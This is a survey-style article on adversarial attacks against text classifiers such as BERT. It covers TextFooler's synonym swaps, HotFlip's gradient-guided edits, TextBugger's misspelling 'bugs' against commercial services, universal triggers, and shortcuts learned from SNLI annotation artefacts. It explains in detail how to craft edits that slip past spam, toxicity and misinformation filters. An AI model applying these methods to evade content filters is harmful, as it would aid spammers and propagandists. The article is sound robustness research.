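# Adversarial examples for text classifiers: model fragility or dataset artefacts?

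## Text classifiers, small edits and dataset artefacts

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set: positive or negative for a film review, say, or sports or business for a news story. Small edits to the text can change the label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, show the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, classified as negative. With "film" changed to "films", BERT's answer became positive. (That is the order in their figure. The caption has the flip running from positive to negative, which looks like a slip, since a reviewer who tells people to skip a film is not recommending it.)

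The altered sentence is an adversarial example, an input edited so that the model's answer changes from right to wrong, although the edit is supposed to leave the right answer unchanged. The edit is called a perturbation, and a procedure that searches for such edits is called an attack. The practice is older than BERT. Spammers were respelling words to get past filters in the early 2000s, and *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) traces research on manipulated inputs back to 2004. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret a changed answer like the one above.

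### From text to label

A neural classifier must first turn text into numbers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works in the model that many of the best-known attacks later targeted. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000. It usually keeps common words whole and breaks rare or misspelt ones into fragments. Each token has a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two published versions. The model adds a second vector for the token's position and a third for which of two sentences it belongs to. Twelve layers then recompute each token's vector using all the others.

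The model puts a special token at the front of every text and uses that token's final vector, C, as a summary of the text. The classifier multiplies C by a matrix W, which has one row per label, to get a score for each label. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become about 0.88 and 0.12. The label with the largest number is the model's answer, written F(x) for a text x. The answer flips when another label's score overtakes the highest one. Every token feeds into C, so swapping any token moves the scores a little, which is enough to flip the answer when the top two scores are nearly tied.

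BERT was trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learned to predict hidden tokens, and to tell whether one sentence really followed another, from about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the resulting parameters on a labelled dataset so that the correct label gets a high probability. The only new parameters are those in W, which adds 1,536 to the existing 110 million for a two-label task. Devlin and colleagues could repeat any of their fine-tuning results in an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors. Because fine-tuning rewards the model for matching the labels in that one dataset, the model can learn to use any feature of the text that helps to match them.

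### The datasets

Five datasets recur throughout the literature.

- IMDB holds 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing. According to Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a negative review scored 4 out of 10 or lower and a positive one 7 or higher, so lukewarm reviews are missing.
- Yelp polarity, which Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built from reviews of businesses, has 560,000 training texts and the same two labels.
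- AG News, from the same paper, has 120,000 training texts, each the title and description of a news article, in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology.
- MR consists of 10,662 single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, half positive and half negative, as Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "rotten_tomatoes"* records. It goes back to Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, and the "film" sentence comes from it.
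- SNLI is a dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, took photo captions as premises and paid crowdworkers to write the hypotheses, 570,152 pairs in all. For "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

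A model can do well on some of these without doing much that resembles reading. One simple baseline that Zhang and colleagues tried counts how often each of 50,000 common words occurs and ignores word order. Its clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test texts, was 88.8% on AG News and 92.2% on Yelp.

The labels are also not always clearly correct. In one MR sentence, a reviewer complains that a film "never took off and always seemed static", yet the label is positive, presumably because the review as a whole was favourable. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgements for each of some 57,000 SNLI pairs. Nearly every pair had a majority label, but all five judgements agreed for only 58% of them. Any claim that an edit leaves the right answer unchanged is subject to the same uncertainty.

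### What counts as an adversarial example

Morris and colleagues start from a text x that a model F classifies correctly. They count an altered text x′ as a successful adversarial example if F(x′) ≠ F(x) and the pair (x, x′) passes a set of yes-or-no tests, which they call constraints. They sort the constraints into four families and illustrate each with an edit to Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

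| Constraint | What it requires | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Few characters change | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect tampering | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

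Which of these matter depends on what the attacker wants. Someone slipping a plagiarised paper past a checker needs it to stay grammatical. Someone distributing pirated PDFs doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the readers know the file is doctored and don't mind. An edit can also preserve the meaning but change the correct label, as when "why" is replaced with "wherefore" and the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. Changing "film" to "films" does well on all four counts. It adds one letter, it is grammatical, few readers would find it suspicious, and advice to skip the films is about as negative as advice to skip the film.

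*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler formula for its attack, TextFooler. The prediction must change, and a similarity score between the original and altered texts must reach a threshold, Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε. The paper's prose also requires that people still give the text the same label, judge its meaning to be the same and find it natural. The formula replaces these human judgements with a computed score, which may not match them. In the stricter sense, an adversarial example is valid only if people judge that the change keeps the right answer and meets the other stated constraints.

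Researchers usually report an attack's success rate, the share of attempted inputs for which it finds an example that fools the model within the attack's constraints. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on a sample of MR sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%, so it succeeded on 86.6% of the sentences BERT had classified correctly. The attack itself checks whether its constraints are met, so the success rate doesn't directly measure whether the examples are valid. Attacks also differ in their access to the model, with white-box attacks using its parameters and gradients and black-box attacks such as TextFooler using only its outputs.

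### Why no edit is invisible

The idea of an adversarial example came to text from work on images, where there is rarely any doubt about whether the original label is still correct after an attack. A digital image is a grid of numbers, typically whole numbers from 0 to 255, and an attacker can change thousands of them by one or two without a person seeing any difference.

Text can't be changed by imperceptibly small amounts. Nothing lies between "film" and "films", and anyone who compares the original sentence with the edited one can see the difference. Zhao and colleagues say that imperceptible noise is impossible in text, and that most changes to a sentence may not even leave it grammatical. A classifier's gradients do indicate how to shift a token's vector slightly to lower the score of the right label. But the shifted vector generally doesn't belong to any token, so the attacker has to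 substitute a real one, which may mean something else. The nearest thing to an exception is an encoding trick, such as replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks identical on screen.

Attacks on text therefore use a different standard, described in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), under which an edit may be visible as long as it preserves the meaning. People are too slow to judge meaning during the search for an edit, as TextFooler queried BERT an average of 1,134 times for each IMDB review. Unlike attacks on images, attacks on text therefore need an automatic substitute for that judgement. They use word and sentence similarity scores, which are cosines of the angle between two word vectors or two sentence vectors, and treat a high score as sameness of meaning.

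### Kinds of edit

Perturbations fall into four broad kinds, including character edits and word substitutions. Character edits misspell a word so that the model no longer recognises it but a human reader can easily correct it. The edited text is not strictly grammatical, and these attacks depend on readers tolerating typos. Word substitutions replace words with supposed synonyms. The argument over validity is mostly about these substitutions, because they are meant to satisfy all four constraints at once.

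Insertions add anything from a single word to a whole distracting sentence, and some attacks also delete words. The most extreme insertion is the universal trigger, a fixed word or phrase that pushes a model towards one label when added to almost any input. Paraphrase attacks rewrite the sentence more freely, without trying to preserve character overlap with the original. Zhao and colleagues generated paraphrases by encoding a sentence as a vector, moving a short distance from it and decoding the result. Given the premise that a man in shorts is grilling, one SNLI classifier correctly labelled "The man is walking his dog" a contradiction, but its label changed to entailment when the sentence became "The man is walking by the dog".

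Most of the founding experiments date from 2017 to 2022, but the same kinds of edit still appear in recent papers. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) lists random characters, typos, synonyms and blind paraphrasing among the ways researchers had tried to fool large language models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that token swaps guided by gradients tend to produce nonsense, while swaps proposed by a masked language model (one trained, like BERT, to fill in hidden words) are much more readable and still succeed. Results vary a lot by target model. In *JevAdvBench* (2026), the classic edits had little effect on Jev, a recent model built to make calibrated decisions.

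The same edits can also be used in training. Data augmentation adds altered copies of training texts to the training set, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2015 with synonyms from a thesaurus. Adversarial training uses perturbations chosen because they fool the model.

### Two ways to fail

All of the attacks above look for cases where the model changes its prediction even though the correct label hasn't changed. A model can also keep its prediction when the correct label has changed. For example, if one word is added to the review so that it begins "Don't skip the film", a classifier that still predicts "negative" is wrong. A small edit intended to change the correct label is called a counterfactual edit.

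Wang and colleagues write the two requirements side by side. Let y be the right label for x and y′ the right label for x′. If y′ = y, a robust model gives F(x′) = y; if y′ ≠ y, it gives F(x′) = y′. They regard the two lines of work as complementary. A model that labelled every text "negative" would be immune to adversarial examples but would fail every counterfactual edit, so low attack success alone can't show that a model classifies text well.

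### Two meanings of "artefact"

The two sides of the dispute use the word "artefact" with different meanings. A dataset artefact is a link between a simple feature and a label that comes from how the data were collected, not from the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes such links from misleading ones that also exist outside the dataset. In its example of bird photographs, waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, as they do in nature, but if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the collection process created that link. A model that relies on either link has learned a shortcut, a rule that fails when the link is absent.

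SNLI shows how this could happen with text. Its workers had to write false captions for many photos, and "The man is sleeping", which appears in the corpus as a contradiction, is false of almost any picture of a man doing something. Bowman and colleagues saw a few workers reuse one sentence across many prompts and told them to stop. If enough workers share such habits, a model can guess the label from the hypothesis alone, and researchers have since measured how often that works.

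The other meaning of "artefact" is a flaw in the test item. An attack can produce a defective text, for which the model's new answer is not a mistake. Morris and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler edited praise for a film, changing "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". BERT's classification changed from positive to negative, and many human readers would have made the same change. An adversarial example that exposes a dataset artefact, meaning a flaw in the training data, is good evidence about the model, whereas a faulty test item is mainly evidence about the attack.

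### Three explanations

The first view is that text classifiers are fragile, so edits that preserve the meaning and would not mislead a human reader regularly make them give wrong answers. The second is that the models have learned shortcuts from flawed training data, and attacks succeed by adding or removing words that happened to be associated with a label in that data. The third is that most of the altered texts are faulty inputs, with changed meanings or broken grammar, so a failure to give the original label proves little about the model.

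## The view that text classifiers are fragile

Many people who regard text classifiers as fragile build attacks themselves. They point out that a fairly simple program can flip the label of most texts it tries by editing them. One of the best known of these programs is TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues.

### How TextFooler searches

TextFooler sends texts to the classifier and reads off the score for each label. First it deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the right label falls. If F_Y(X) is that score for the full text X, and F_Y(X∖w) is the score once word w is gone, the importance of w is

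I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

When the deletion alone flips the answer, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score, which pushes such words up the ranking. It takes stop words such as "the" and "when" off the list, because swapping them tends to wreck the grammar. Then it starts with the most important remaining word and looks for a replacement:

1. It fetches the 50 words whose vectors lie nearest to the original word's, with a cosine of at least 0.7. The vectors are a set that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together.
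2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards it if the sentence similarity score falls below a threshold. The score comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns a sentence into a vector.
4. It runs the classifier on each surviving version. If any of them flips the label, TextFooler returns the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the right label's score the most and goes on to the next word.

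(There is a wrinkle in step 3. The paper's prose compares each new version with the original text, but its pseudocode compares it with the text as altered so far. On that reading the meaning could drift a little with every swap.)

Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up a fixed score for each word, plus a constant bias of −0.5, and labels a review positive when the total is above zero. In the review "delightful and funny but slow", "delightful" scores +1.4, "funny" +0.9, "slow" −0.8 and the other words zero. The total is 1.4 + 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.5 = +1.0, so the label is positive. Removing "delightful" would lower the total to −0.4, while removing "funny" would lower it only to +0.1, so "delightful" is the word to attack. Replacing it with one of its neighbours, "pleasing", which scores only +0.2, gives 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the label flips to negative. TextFooler searches in the same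 way when it attacks BERT, although BERT doesn't add up fixed word scores.

Most people would still call a pleasing and funny but slow film a decent one. On the fragility view, the classifier is at fault for scoring two words so differently when they mean nearly the same thing. One could reply that "pleasing" is fainter praise than "delightful", and that the label of a mixed review ought to be sensitive to faint praise. That seems fair for the toy review, but it is less convincing for a clear-cut one. In an example from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler took the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" and changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The classifier's answer flipped, though the complaint is about as harsh as before.

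### What TextFooler did to BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 sampled test texts from each of several datasets. One of these, "Fake news", contains articles from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
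| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

The IMDB result is probably the most striking. The average review has 215 words, so changing 6.1% of them means changing about 13. The AG News result is weaker evidence that small edits are enough, because TextFooler had to change more than a fifth of the words. Pretraining gave BERT only limited protection. An older convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.2% to 0.0% after TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words.

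To test how much the ranking of words matters, Jin and colleagues repeated the attack on randomly chosen words, changing the same share of words and picking replacements by the same procedure. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News, so it is fairly robust to most swaps but not to selected ones. Calling the model "fragile" therefore has to mean that most texts have a close rewording on which it fails, and that an attacker can easily find it. This can be true even when test accuracy is high, because test accuracy is an average over texts that nobody chose to cause errors.

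All of this depends on the original labels still being correct for the altered texts. Jin and colleagues tested this by having two university-educated native English speakers per task judge 100 MR sentences and 100 SNLI pairs. The SNLI texts came from the attack on BERT, but the MR texts came from the attack on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, so the test doesn't directly cover the MR result for BERT.

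| What the judges rated | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the originals, from 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered texts | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity of meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

For the last row, "similar" counted as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. A rough correction is to count every label disagreement as a failed attack. TextFooler would still have succeeded on about 88% of the MR sentences that the LSTM had classified correctly, and on about 81% of the SNLI pairs that BERT had classified correctly. If these judges were right, faulty texts account for only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

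That condition is uncertain, because the human evaluation used only two judges and 100 texts per task, and later human studies, including the one by Morris and colleagues, cast doubt on the quality of TextFooler's examples. Jin and colleagues also list some failures, such as changing "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money" and "is biking" to "is motorcycle". They also warn that a swap can be harmless in one task but change the correct answer in another. For example, the premise that a kid is running entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", so a model is correct to change its answer from entailment to neutral after that swap.

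### Using the gradient

TextFooler has to test its replacements one at a time, but an attacker with white-box access can estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this for single characters, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) expressed the method in terms of token vectors.

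Let L be the model's loss for the wrong label that the attacker wants, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that label. A lower L brings the model closer to the wrong answer. Let e_i be the vector of the token now in the text, and e_v the vector of a possible replacement v. A first-order Taylor expansion treats L as a straight line near e_i:

L(e_v) ≈ L(e_i) + (e_v − e_i) · ∇L,

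where ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the token's vector, taken at e_i. The term L(e_i) is the same for every candidate, so the attacker picks the v that minimises

(e_v − e_i) · ∇L.

One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the gradient. Scoring each candidate then takes a single dot product, and Wallace and colleagues report that scoring the whole vocabulary this way took less computation than running the model once more.

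The original HotFlip formula is written differently but is equivalent. Ebrahimi and colleagues look for the change that most increases J, the loss on the correct label. They represent each character as a one-hot vector x, with a 1 in that character's position and 0 everywhere else. Changing character a to b subtracts 1 at position a and adds 1 at position b, so the estimated change in loss is ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a. In a model that looks up a vector e for each symbol, the chain rule gives ∂J/∂x_b = e_b · ∇J, so the difference becomes (e_b − e_a) · ∇J.

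The toy classifier shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose it turns its total score s into a probability of "positive" with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The loss for "negative" is then log(1 + e^s), and its slope at s = 1.0 is 0.73. Swapping "delightful" for "pleasing" lowers s by 1.2, so the estimated change in loss is 0.73 × (−1.2) = −0.88. The true change is −0.72. The estimate overstates the drop because the slope shrinks as s falls. Rough estimates are good enough for ranking candidates. Both HotFlip and the method of Wallace and colleagues then use a beam search, which keeps several promising partial edits at each step instead of only the best one.

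The formula doesn't take meaning into account, so on its own it could replace "delightful" with "dreadful". When Ebrahimi and colleagues tried HotFlip on whole words, they therefore required a word similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they didn't allow changes to stop words. Under those rules, and with at most two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the film-review sentences that their classifier had labelled correctly. They concluded that such examples pose less of a threat to models that read whole words. This result is a problem for the fragility view. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, since TextFooler used other word vectors and could change as many words as it needed. But a range from 2% to well over 80% suggests that the success rate depends heavily on which edits the attacker allows.

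### Misspellings

The case for fragility is stronger for character edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level classifier of AG News stories, using HotFlip to change up to 10% of the characters. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of the stories, even counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence. In one story about Soweto's 100th birthday, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classification from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence. The researchers disallowed edits that produced another word from the vocabulary, to make a change of meaning less likely.

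The alterations barely affected human readers' accuracy. Crowdworkers labelled 600 stories, half of them altered versions that the network had misclassified. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean stories and 85.71% on the altered ones.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also examined how a single wrong character changes the model's internal representation of a word. They took the vector that the network computes for a misspelt word and listed the real words nearest to it. For "loral", a misspelling of "local", these included "moral" and "coral". For "pas!t", from "past", they included "pasture" and "pastor". The network thus represented the misspellings as similar to words with other meanings, although a reader would recover the intended word from the context.

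Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, tried misspellings on commercial services. Their attack has five kinds of "bug", which turn "foolish" into:

- "f oolish", by inserting a space
- "folish", by deleting a letter
- "fooilsh", by swapping two neighbouring letters
- "fo0lish", by substituting a character that looks similar or sits nearby on the keyboard
- "silly", by substituting a nearby word

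Many models of the time kept a fixed dictionary and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" vector. Misspelling "terrible" therefore had much the same effect as deleting it, except that a reader could still see it. (BERT works with fragments instead, and may or may not recover the word from them.)

Without access to the model's internals, TextBugger first finds the sentences that contribute most to the label, then ranks their words by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler does. It tries all five bugs on each word and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score the most. These are its 2018 results on IMDB reviews. The last column shows the success rate after Li and colleagues ran the altered texts through a Microsoft spelling checker.

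| Service | Accuracy before | Attack success | Words changed | Success after spell-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.3% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Microsoft | 89.6% | 100.0% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| IBM | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Google | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |

For the Amazon reviews, 1.2% of the words is fewer than three per review. On the models that Li and colleagues trained themselves, random changes to 10% of the words succeeded less than 3% of the time. They also asked 297 crowdworkers to label altered and unaltered texts. The workers gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones. When told to mark suspicious wording, they found only 30.1% of the bugs, a lower rate than for errors already in the texts.

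The spelling checker removed most of the damage, so part of the weakness lay in how those services handled unfamiliar strings, which a fairly ordinary tool could fix. But the checker corrected fewer than 10% of the word substitutions, and an attacker who expects a spelling checker can use more of those.

An experiment with Arabic sentiment classifiers makes it harder to attribute their errors to the altered texts. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, attacked five BERT-style models by adding diacritics, the small marks that show vowels in Arabic and that writers usually leave out. The accuracy of one model, AraBERT, fell from 94% to 2%. Another, MARBERT, fell only from 99% to 94%, even though the attack edited its texts more heavily. If added diacritics generally made a tweet impossible to classify, MARBERT should have failed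 as well. Its pretraining data included many tweets in dialect and mixed scripts, and Alajmi and colleagues suggest that this exposure helped it against a similar attack, in which they replaced letters with lookalikes. However, the experiment had no human readers, and a diacritic can turn one Arabic word into another, so some of AraBERT's apparent errors may not be errors.

### Why blame the model?

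A text classifier is meant to reproduce human judgements. If people give a review the same label after it is edited but the classifier changes its label, the classifier is wrong, however strange the edit looks and however unlike the test set the text is. This argument depends on evidence that readers' judgements stay the same. That evidence is good for misspellings, which lowered readers' accuracy by one or two percentage points in the studies. It is weaker for word swaps, where even TextFooler's own judges gave a different label to 8% or 15% of the altered texts.

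The attacks also take little effort. TextFooler and TextBugger need only the scores that a public service may return to any customer, and a script can send a thousand queries unattended. An attacker who can't query the target that often can build examples against their own model and try them on the target, which sometimes works quite well. Examples that Li and colleagues made against a simple logistic regression model fooled one commercial toxicity detector 54.3% of the time. But Jin and colleagues' convolutional network still correctly labelled 84.1% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, not far below its usual 89.2%. Weak spots seem to differ a good deal from model to model, so an attacker usually does better with access to the target.

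It matters that these attacks take little effort, because some people have a reason to fool classifiers. Film reviewers have no stake in how a classifier labels their reviews, but spammers do have a stake in how their emails are labelled, as do people whose posts a platform keeps removing. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, a 2025 paper on email filters, describes earlier work in which altered spam got past machine-learning filters more than 90% of the time. Even if random edits rarely work, a spammer can keep trying until one version gets through, then send that version to everyone.

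Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a benchmark around this situation. In their example, a foreign actor wants to start a panic with the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" If the platform blocks it, the actor can try again with "coming" in place of "approaching". The benchmark has four tasks: detecting articles from hyperpartisan outlets, sentences that use propaganda techniques, claims that the evidence refutes, and rumours on Twitter. Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks against four classifiers. The most effective overall was BERT-ATTACK, which uses BERT to generate replacement words. Averaged over the classifiers, it changed 90% of the decisions on hyperpartisan news, 83% on fact-checking, 72% on propaganda and 62% on rumours, using 76 to 910 queries per text.

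One successful attack was against a sentence that began "Despite the hysteria of the left", which an LSTM had labelled as propaganda with about 95% certainty. After 26 attempts, BERT-ATTACK replaced "Despite" with "Given" and the label flipped, even though the phrase about hysteria, presumably the reason for the label, was still there. Newer models weren't reliably safer, as fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma were often easier to fool than BERT.

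Przybyła and colleagues then read the 80 altered texts that had scored best on their automatic measure, 20 from each task, and judged that 82.5% of them kept the original meaning closely enough. This sample favours the attack, because it contains the best texts from a strong attack on the weakest classifier. The results also differed widely between tasks. All 20 propaganda sentences kept their meaning closely enough, but 8 of the 20 rumours had changed substantially. Some of the fact-checking edits altered a name or a date, such as turning "an American 1986 film" into "an American 1987 film", which changes the correct answer.

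Przybyła and colleagues gave their attackers unlimited queries and numerical scores, though they acknowledge that platforms reveal almost nothing of the kind. Their figures above also count any change of decision, whereas someone evading a filter needs fake news to pass as real. That was much harder to achieve with TextFooler than making real news look fake. On rumours, however, all four classifiers did worse when only attempts to get a correctly flagged rumour past the classifier were counted. Przybyła and colleagues advise platforms to test a filter against current attacks before using it, and not to let it make the final decision alone.

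More recent attacks on the same kind of filter have also succeeded. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) changed the decision in 97% of attempts on this benchmark, including attempts on an adversarially trained model. However, human judges found that only 7% of a sample of the altered texts kept the original meaning.

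In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) used a language model to rewrite news articles in a different tone without changing any facts, making real stories sound negative and fake ones positive. They didn't use the detectors to choose the wording, so the usual worry about unlimited queries doesn't apply. On 90 political articles, the F1 score of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, fell from 81.3 to 59.8. (F1 combines the share of fakes a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Here it is averaged over the two labels, and 100 is perfect.) Two language models that worked from a prompt alone lost only about five points each, but they started from lower scores.

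These rewrites change much more than a single word, so they provide less evidence about sensitivity to tiny edits than TextFooler's results do, but they are closer to what a real propagandist might try. An expert compared 30 of the rewritten articles with the originals and found the facts intact in 70% to 100% of them, depending on the tone, including all ten of the neutral versions checked. Neutral versions of fake articles also evaded detection most often. Llama 3.1, one of the two prompted models, correctly labelled 22 of the 45 original fake articles as fake, but labelled 10 of those 22 as real after they were rewritten in a neutral tone. Tahmasebi and colleagues think the detectors associate neutral writing with real news and emotional writing with fake news, perhaps because news agencies try to sound neutral and fake stories often don't.

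## The view that attacks expose shortcuts learned from the data

If Tahmasebi and colleagues are right that their news detectors had learned a shortcut, the detectors were doing what their training rewarded. Errors from such a shortcut are evidence about the dataset as much as about the network, and other networks trained on the same data should make them too. Most of the evidence for this view comes from SNLI, partly because researchers know much about how people wrote it.

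### Guessing the answer without the premise

An NLI label describes how a hypothesis relates to its premise, so the hypothesis alone should be a poor guide to the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this by training a simple classifier on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises. The classifier, fastText, only uses which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur. It labelled 67.0% of the test pairs correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) got 69.0% with a neural network.

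The workers who created SNLI had to write three hypotheses for each photo caption: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Gururangan and colleagues think the workers relied on quick methods for writing each kind.

- For a true hypothesis, they made the caption vaguer. A dog became an animal, a guitar became an instrument, and an exact number became "some" or "at least". Sometimes they just deleted words. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses every word comes from the premise, against 0.2% of the others.
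- For a possibly true one, they added a plausible detail, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad") or a purpose. A woman selling bamboo sticks was doing it "to help provide for her family". These hypotheses are longer, with a median of nine tokens, whereas 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.
- For a false one, they negated something, or put the people in the photo to sleep. Many of the photos show dogs, which is probably why "cat" is so common in contradictions.

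The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Besides "There are animals outdoors", their sample answers included puppies running "to catch a stick".

The problem is that the sample as a whole leans towards certain kinds of hypothesis. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, these artefacts don't make any particular example incorrect.

A model that is also given the premise might not use these clues. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis, and "hard" pairs, which it had labelled incorrectly. Three of the best NLI models of the time scored 92% to 93% on the easy pairs and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. They concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts. That seems right, but the models must also have used the premise, because a model using only fastText's clues would have got nearly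 all of the hard pairs wrong. Some of the gap may also have other causes, since pairs that a simple classifier gets wrong could be harder or more ambiguous in general.

A model that does well without the premise isn't always evidence of bad data. Poliak and colleagues trained models on only the hypotheses from ten NLI datasets and beat guessing the most common label on six of them. One of the six, SPR, has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which is true of experts in almost any premise, so the model may have learned some facts about the world. Another, FN+, has a clearer artefact. Its builders made many of the non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in an unsuitable word, which often broke the grammar. Poliak and colleagues read samples of the model's correct answers and found that 88% of the "entailed" hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of the "not entailed" ones. A model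 that had learned this pattern would presumably lean towards "not entailed" after any clumsy edit, which an attacker could easily mistake for general fragility.

Replacing the crowdworkers with language models has not solved the problem. Proebsting (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B recreate part of SNLI, and classifiers given only the hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only BERT trained on the human-written data scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's version, so GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain the crowdworkers' patterns in a stronger form.

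### Pointwise mutual information

To find the words that give a label away, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ].

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p(word) gives log [ p(class | word) / p(class) ], which is easier to compute by hand. The PMI is zero if the word carries no information about the class, and positive if the class is more common than usual when the word is present.

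In Poliak and colleagues' counts for SNLI, for example, 88% of hypotheses containing "sleeping" are labelled contradiction. Each of the three labels makes up about a third of the data, so the word's PMI with contradiction (using natural logarithms) is log(0.88 / 0.333) = 0.97. "Nobody" appeared 52 times in their sample, always in a contradiction. Its PMI with contradiction is log 3 = 1.10, the highest possible value with three equally common labels.

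Raw PMI gives the maximum score even to a word that occurs only once, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count. If a word occurs five times, always in contradictions, its smoothed share of contradictions is 105/305, or 34%, and its PMI falls to 0.03. A word that occurs 5,000 times, 4,400 of them in contradictions, still has a share of 4,500/5,300, or 85%, and a PMI of 0.94.

None of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of contradictions, so a classifier has to combine many clues to get two thirds of the labels right.

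### Universal triggers

Those results concern ordinary test pairs. Wallace and colleagues connected them to attacks. TextFooler looks for a separate edit for each text, but a universal trigger has to work on almost any text, so Wallace and colleagues searched for the trigger t that minimises the average loss over a dataset D:

t* = arg min_t E_{x∼D} [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ].

Here "t; x" is the text x with the trigger t placed in front of it, f is the model, and L is again the loss for the wrong label ỹ that the attacker wants. Triggers are informative about shortcuts because the loss is averaged over texts. A word that exploits an oddity of one sentence doesn't lower the loss on the others, so a word with a low average loss must correspond to something the model does in general.

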